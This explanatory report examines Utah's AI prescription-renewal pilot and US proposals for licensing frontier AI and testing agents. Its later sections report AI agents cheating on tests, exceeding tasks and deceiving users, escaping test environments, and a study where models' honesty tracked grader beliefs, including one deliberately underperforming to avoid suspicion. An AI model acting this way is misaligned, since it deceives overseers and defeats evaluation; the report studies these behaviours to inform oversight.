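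A better test would not have required a waiver. A clinic could have had the agent interview patients who wanted renewals while their own doctors, using the patients' full medical records, decided the requests as usual. Comparing the decisions would have shown how often the agent would have renewed a drug that a better-informed doctor refused. The retinopathy software IDx-DR was tested in a 900-patient trial before the FDA let it work alone.

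According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, and state officials adopted a number of them. Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah also examined the drug list, and the company removed several riskier drugs on their advice. But ABC News reported in July 2026 that the five specialists who oversaw the programme had expertise in AI and none was a doctor.

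Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article published that March, noted that the system launched with little evidence of its performance and no plan for an independent evaluation afterwards.

### Three phases and 250 patients

The agreement sets out a staged rollout:

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
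| Doctors review | Every decision | Every decision | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| When they review | Before the order reaches the pharmacy | Afterwards | Afterwards |
| Main measures | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with doctors, technical success | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Under the agreement, doctors' review in the first phase covers 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead says that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes.

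This matters because some of the drugs are much more dangerous than others. Only five of the 192 are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 would ask for one of those five. Doctors could finish phase one having seen very few cases in which a mistake could cause a serious bleed.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark for any of it, including the rate of agreement with reviewers that the office's general guidance describes. Officials later said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before moving on, which leaves them free to decide what meets that standard.

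The second phase may also turn out weaker than the agreement requires. Under the agreement, doctors must review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described a check on 10% of cases. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so either version could apply.

### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. In the plan included in that agreement, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the state medical board.

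The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care. They pointed out that the board has only an advisory role, and invited it to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it did not address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once doctors stopped approving orders in advance.

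Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed some of the medical criticism. Surescripts records show which drugs a patient has collected, but they don't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a specialist's note explaining why the patient should stop a drug. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full medical record, or to arrange a free telehealth appointment, before any renewal. It instead recommended requiring the company to offer both, while letting patients decline and give a reason.

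The office had a serious argument for the milder rule. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a stricter rule could exclude many of the people the service might help most. Existing practice is also flawed, since doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's approval.

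But the office had no error rate for any of these alternatives, so it could not show that the agent was as safe as they were. It also acknowledged that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

Another part of the argument was weaker. The office reasoned that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo noted that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and went on to propose laboratory tests for several others:

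| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90, and current laboratory results |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A doctor's visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
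| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals.

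These were substantial changes to propose four months after launch. Doctors' review in phase one had given patients some protection, which supports the state's case for a staged rollout. But the concerns about blood thinners and steroids came from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, whom officials could have consulted before the launch.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a later discussion with the medical board, lists the removal of one drug, changes to the terms of service and an independent evaluation that had begun. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that members discussed forming a working group with the office, whose director later said the group had been set up. One member, James Sutton, reminded colleagues that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

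### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They thought that 69% of the referrals were appropriate and the rest overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, that gives:

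| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 19 | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gave the number of cases. The pilot was still in phase one, so if the state followed the agreement, the cases came from no more than 250 patients. Some patients renewed several drugs, so there may have been more cases than patients. With 250 cases, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations and could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction, or by nearly seven with 100 cases.

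When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. This method can only increase agreement, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

The second doctor agreed with the first doctor's objection in about a third of the disputed cases (3% out of 9%). If objections were random, the second doctor would have objected in only about 9% of those cases. Most of the disputes may have been ordinary differences between doctors, but in some the agent had probably missed something that doctors consistently want to know.

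The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Testing this claim properly would require two doctors to review the same random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations or each other's answers.

Doctronic could also use the results to change the agent. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. That might spare patients unnecessary delays, but the 91% would not cover cases that the old version referred and the new one approved. The agreement does not specify which changes to the AI require new testing. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom the state lists as an adviser, warned that a company may be able to change a product significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

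### What 250 cases can show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after three months the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but officials concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

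Suppose phase one ends without a serious error in 250 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not happen to occur in so few cases. If the agent makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is approximately:

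highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

One serious error in the 250 would raise the first limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%. For a single class of drugs, the limits are much looser. If only ten patients had asked for a blood thinner and all ten renewals were sound, the true error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26%. (The rule of three is too crude for so few cases, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

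The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the company doesn't change the agent. Each assumption is doubtful here. For example, the first users of an online prescription service may be more comfortable with technology than later users and better at describing their symptoms.

The agent may make fewer than 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, and its true error rate may be lower than a busy doctor's. But 250 cases are too few to establish that, and the state has no measured error rate for doctors to compare with the agent's.

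Reviewing 3,000 cases could take years. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. If it had not yet reached 250 patients, it was adding fewer than 36 a month, and at that pace the next 1,000 would take more than two years.

Doctors would be slow to find rare errors in phase three. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error a month. If doctors check a random 5–10% of renewals, they would find such an error only once every 10 to 20 months on average. Patients or pharmacists might report one sooner, but only if they connected the harm to the renewal.

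### Why agreement with doctors is not outcome evidence

Doctronic's reviewers used the information the agent had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the agent lacked an important fact, the reviewer usually lacked it too. Suppose a patient takes metformin, and a hospital test last month showed her kidneys were failing. She doesn't mention the test, and Surescripts has no record of it. The agent recommends renewal, the reviewing doctor approves, and the case counts as agreement.

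The same problem arises with lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug on the list. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure but the AI cannot. Adding reviewers who work from the same screen would not solve this, even if they all agreed with each other.

Even a correct renewal decision might not improve anyone's health. The case for the pilot is that easier renewals will stop people from running out of medicine. The state's memo cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription, including its cost. Faster renewals can't help people who stop because of side effects or because they can't afford the drug. They may also harm some patients, because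 doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and a visit about blood pressure pills may uncover another health problem.

A health system could test whether patients benefit by offering the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, then comparing how many days each group goes without medicine. Pharmacy records would supply most of the data. A larger and longer study could count emergency visits and overdue check-ups.

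After three months, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. Checking safety first is sensible, but while doctors were still approving every renewal, the state could also have measured whether patients ran out of medicine less often, since that doesn't depend on removing the doctor.

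### The pilots that followed

In July 2026, ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first 12-month term ended in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary published on 1 December, describes the pilot as still running under an agreement with the state, so the office had presumably extended the agreement. It does not mention which phase the pilot had reached.

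Meanwhile, the state had approved three more pilots in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The new partners included two of the state's large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) noted in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new AI systems could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

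Nolla Health's acne service is the clearest extension of what Utah allowed Doctronic to do. Its AI was the first in the state permitted to write initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla's agreement, like Doctronic's, has three stages of review by doctors. A first prescription is harder for an AI than a renewal because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen a drug. But the service treats only one condition, and a wrong decision about acne will usually do less harm than one about a blood thinner. A few hundred cases are also better evidence about a product for one condition than about one that covers 192 drugs.

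The main improvement in the October pilots is that the state announced them with outside evaluators already in the plan, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). For Doctronic, the state arranged an independent evaluation only after the launch and months of criticism. An evaluator who starts after the launch has to rely more on data that the company chose to collect.

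When the state prepared its slides for the medical board, it had about 40 more proposals to assess and was working on a permanent law. The office's draft of 24 November, which Nonalgorithmic describes, would count a doctor's review as meaningful only if the doctor evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and has enough time and information to judge it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the reviews in Doctronic's second and third phases would not qualify. A system without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

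## Proposals for approving AI agents, and what current tests can show

Each of Utah's agreements covers one product that does one job. The main proposals before the US Congress at the end of 2026 instead concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few large companies develop these models, and other firms build them into agents. The same model might renew prescriptions for one customer and write trading software for another.

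### Approving a model or approving a use

A state that approves a prescription agent can say what counts as an error, which patients an error could hurt and how well doctors do the same job, but nobody can specify these things for a model that has no particular job. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* argues that the FDA's approach therefore fits individual applications best, and that identifying all of a base model's possible harms in advance may be impossible. For base models, it suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It also says developers should document their models well enough for others to evaluate the applications built on them.

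Some dangers come from the model itself. A model that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous even if most customers use it for other things, and a thief who copies it can ignore any conditions attached to its approved uses. But a model that passes a safety test for cyberattacks may still renew a patient's prescription for the wrong blood thinner, so the model and its uses need separate approval.

### Licences modelled on drug regulation

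The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons for regulating general-purpose models from the FDA's oversight of drugs and medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examined whether AI meets the conditions under which approval regulation works. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before it takes the next step, and the regulator can veto that step based on the results.

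The power to require tests and the power to veto a product reinforce each other. A regulator can insist on a particular test because the firm needs the result to sell anything. A firm with more products in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will soon apply again. The US memorandum on federal AI requires testing but includes no veto, because each agency judges its own results.

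Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that drug regulation mostly meets and frontier AI mostly doesn't:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model whose behaviour changes when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools |
| Identifiable firms | Each drug has a sponsor that submits the evidence | The largest developers are well known, but many other firms modify and deploy their models |
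| Known harms and ways to measure them | Decades of data on problems such as liver damage | Harms that nobody has seen before, with no reliable probabilities |
| Testing that the regulator can observe | Developers register drugs before testing them on people | Developers document their tests inconsistently and often keep them private |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers, doctors and pharmacies deal mainly in approved drugs | Large training runs need data centres, whose owners could detect them, but small modifications are easy to conceal |

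They stress that AI may meet these conditions later. Even drug regulation has gaps. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Close supervision also takes many people. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce supervises AI developers.

*Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists three urgent steps and four more that governments should seriously pursue before requiring model approval.

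Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes requiring approval at all. It questions what "proven safe" could mean for a model, and argues that a licence for software that generates speech looks like unconstitutional censorship. It favours voluntary testing, shared information about threats and early access for network defenders.

The objection about proof is strong against licensing a general model but weaker against licensing a single use. For IDx's retinopathy software, the FDA accepted a trial designed to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and didn't ask the company to prove that the software was safe in every sense. Utah could have set a similar condition for prescription renewals, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent for a model that can do almost any office job.

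### Temporary waivers and liability

Time-limited waivers with a staged rollout, such as Utah's, work well when mistakes are common, quick to notice and easy to reverse. They work much less well for rare, serious errors, because the early stages include too few cases to reveal them reliably.

Liability requires no evidence before launch. Courts make developers pay for harm afterwards, and that threat is supposed to make them test properly. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine the two approaches in a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

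Liability has the advantage of letting the developer, who knows the product best, choose the tests. But it works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the software, and many people who received Robodebt notices did not know that a program had averaged their income. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one federal blueprint, argues that liability for severe harm would give the blueprint's other duties consequences. It points out that the blueprint states this liability only as a principle, and that someone still has to write a workable legal standard.

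Legislators don't have to choose only one of these. Drug makers need approval and patients can still sue them.

### What the three bills would require

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer must show, to whom, and before which step:

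| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What must the developer show? | Results of an evaluation, with no binding federal safety standard to meet | Results good enough to win approval | That the model meets the government's safety standards |
| To whom? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations and the regulator | Government evaluators inside the company |
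| Before which step? | No routine approval, though the government could block a dangerous model | Release | Use inside the company, as well as release |

The last row matters because developers use new models themselves before they sell them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders about incidents in which companies had lost control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal use and release. A licence that applies only at release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late to prevent such incidents.

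The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and would let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies should show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

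The bills also differ on whether the government should do the testing. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article from June 2026, supported an earlier version of Trahan's proposal. It argued for licensed private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet and somebody has to invent them quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry. It also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment is only as strong as the agency that enforces it. That agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

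Private verifiers could be independent if the regulator assigned them. Developers who could choose and pay their own verifiers would have an advantage similar to that of the Canadian departments that pick the experts who review their systems.

Existing laws require less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

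The AI developer Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### What tests of agents show now

Developers usually publish benchmark scores, which measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to performance in a particular office, though an employer might reasonably treat this result as evidence that the model can do office work.

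An employer could compare several models by giving them tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. This could show differences that don't appear in benchmark scores. For example, two models that tie on a benchmark might average 80% and 65% on the employer's tasks.

This would be local validation, which many courts that used risk scores put off for years. The graders could also record the kinds of mistakes each model made, which an average score doesn't show.

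Hand grading depends on the graders' judgement, and another employer with different work might rank the same models in the opposite order. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful if an employee checks its work.

An approving body needs to know how competent an agent is and how often it cheats, for example by altering a test so that faulty work passes. An average rate of cheating can be misleading too. Suppose a tester runs an agent equally often in each of 25 scenarios, and it cheats in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. Its overall rate would be 0.8%, but a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating. Repeating the same 25 scenarios would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't show how the agent behaves in other scenarios.

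Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores. NIST, the US standards agency that runs CAISI, explains that agents can cheat on a task with the same tools they use to solve it. CAISI searched its old test records and found agents that had solved tasks with information they would not have had in real use. People confirmed each case that CAISI reported, but NIST acknowledges that the search may have missed others.

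Developers can cheat too. DebugML describes Meerkat, a tool that looks for patterns across many records of agents' work, because some violations can't be seen in any single record. It found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. An approving body that accepts applicants' scores without examining the records is letting applicants certify themselves.

### An open-ended range of actions

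Older systems had few possible outputs. A risk score is a number, and Nasdaq's model could only change a waiting time within fixed limits. An agent with access to a computer can send emails, delete files, install software or look for passwords, and it can combine these actions in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

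Tests tend to cover failures people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Limits outside the model can help, as they do with trading algorithms. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, however badly it behaves. But each limit makes the agent less useful, and it works only if the agent can't get around it. Jacobs's office says AI models have already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

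### A new model every few months

AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new one can perform differently. On the same computer-use test, OpenAI reported that its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored 72.6% and took 40 minutes. A pilot can easily outlast a model. Doctronic's was still in its first phase after seven months. If a company changes the underlying model during a pilot, some of the evidence will come from a version of the product that is no longer in use.

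The FDA's change control plans can cover a planned retraining, but a developer can't easily describe in advance how a completely new model will behave. The safest rule would be to repeat every important test on each new model. This would be practical for tests on stored or simulated cases but much harder for a trial that takes a year.

The model is also only part of the product. OpenAI reported that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than other frontier models on test tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. To compare the models fairly, OpenAI ran them with generic software and without some protections that its customers normally get. That was sensible for comparing models, but an approving body needs results for the complete product, with the tools, instructions and safeguards that people will use.

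### Models that behave well for the grader

A modern AI model may detect that someone is testing it and change its behaviour, which ImageChecker could not do. Developers train many models through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each answer. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When both lead to the same answers, the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it learned.

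Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies each of early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, then trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse.

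Each copy then did a coding task in which it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. An examiner who tested only the copy from late in training that expected honesty to be rewarded would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. That result would have been weak evidence of how the model would behave when it expected a different reward, or when nobody was grading it.

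The experiment used unfinished versions of one model, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so it doesn't show that products on sale are this unreliable. The researchers also had to implant the beliefs through training, because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one example, the newer GPT-5.5 did recognise the conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user. The researchers also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

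People change their behaviour when observed too, as the radiologists who tested Second Look may have done. But a regulator can limit that effect by using records from ordinary practice. With an agent, the regulator also needs to make test cases hard to distinguish from real ones and keep checking random samples after launch.

### Testing an agent thousands of times

Supporters of agents have a good answer to many of these concerns, which is that agents are easier to test than any earlier decision-maker. At the 40 minutes per task that OpenAI reported for Astra, a hundred copies working at once would finish 3,000 test cases in 20 hours. In Utah, doctors could need years to review that many renewals. If the copies made no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors on similar cases would probably be below about 0.1%.

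Testers can also choose the cases. They could simulate 1,000 patients who take blood thinners, including some who don't mention a recent bleed, instead of waiting for a few real ones. They could also give an agent the same benefit claim twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, to test directly for one kind of discrimination. This would work less well on a human official, who would remember the first claim.

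Cheap testing mostly solves the problem of frequent new models, because a regulator can rerun the same cases on each one. It also helps with actions that nobody listed in advance, since thousands of varied runs will reveal some of them. It helps much less when models can tell they are being tested, because rerunning the tests would only repeat the misleading result.

Grading can also cost more than running the agent. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each of 3,000 cases, the work would take 500 hours. An AI grader would be faster, but models can favour their own output. Testers can avoid some of this work by building the right answer into a case, such as by including a kidney test result that should stop a renewal. They would still need experts to grade tasks without a single right answer, and real patients to learn what people forget to tell the agent.

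### The cost of delay and the cost of error

Testing delays good agents as well as bad ones. Suppose there is a chance *q* that an agent does more harm than good. If it is bad, it does harm *H* each month and runs for *M* months before anyone stops it. If it is good, it brings a benefit *B* each month. A test that takes *D* months and reliably catches a bad agent is worth the wait if:

*q* × *M* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D* × *B*

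If *q* is 10%, and a bad agent does as much harm each month as a good one does good, the result depends on the two lengths of time. The last two columns are in months of a good agent's benefit:

| Length of the test | Time before anyone stops a bad agent | Expected harm avoided | Expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 months | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.1 | 0.9 |

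A short test is worthwhile when errors can stay hidden for a long time, as they did in Michigan, where MiDAS made fraud findings without human review for nearly two years. The year-long test would be worthwhile only if a bad agent's monthly harm were more than 4.5 times a good agent's monthly benefit. That might be true for blood thinners but is less likely for acne cream.

The argument about licences is hard to settle partly because nobody has reliable numbers for frontier models. The Americans for Responsible Innovation letter describes the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". If that is right, even a small *q* could justify a long delay. Carpenter and Ezell caution that imagining a terrible outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule. Delay can also be dangerous if it keeps a model from people who could use it to find and fix security flaws before criminals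 exploit them, although a regulator could give those people access first.

The argument that approval requirements cause delay is weakest for simulated tests, which can be finished in days. It is stronger for long trials with real people and for a licensing agency with too few staff to read the results.
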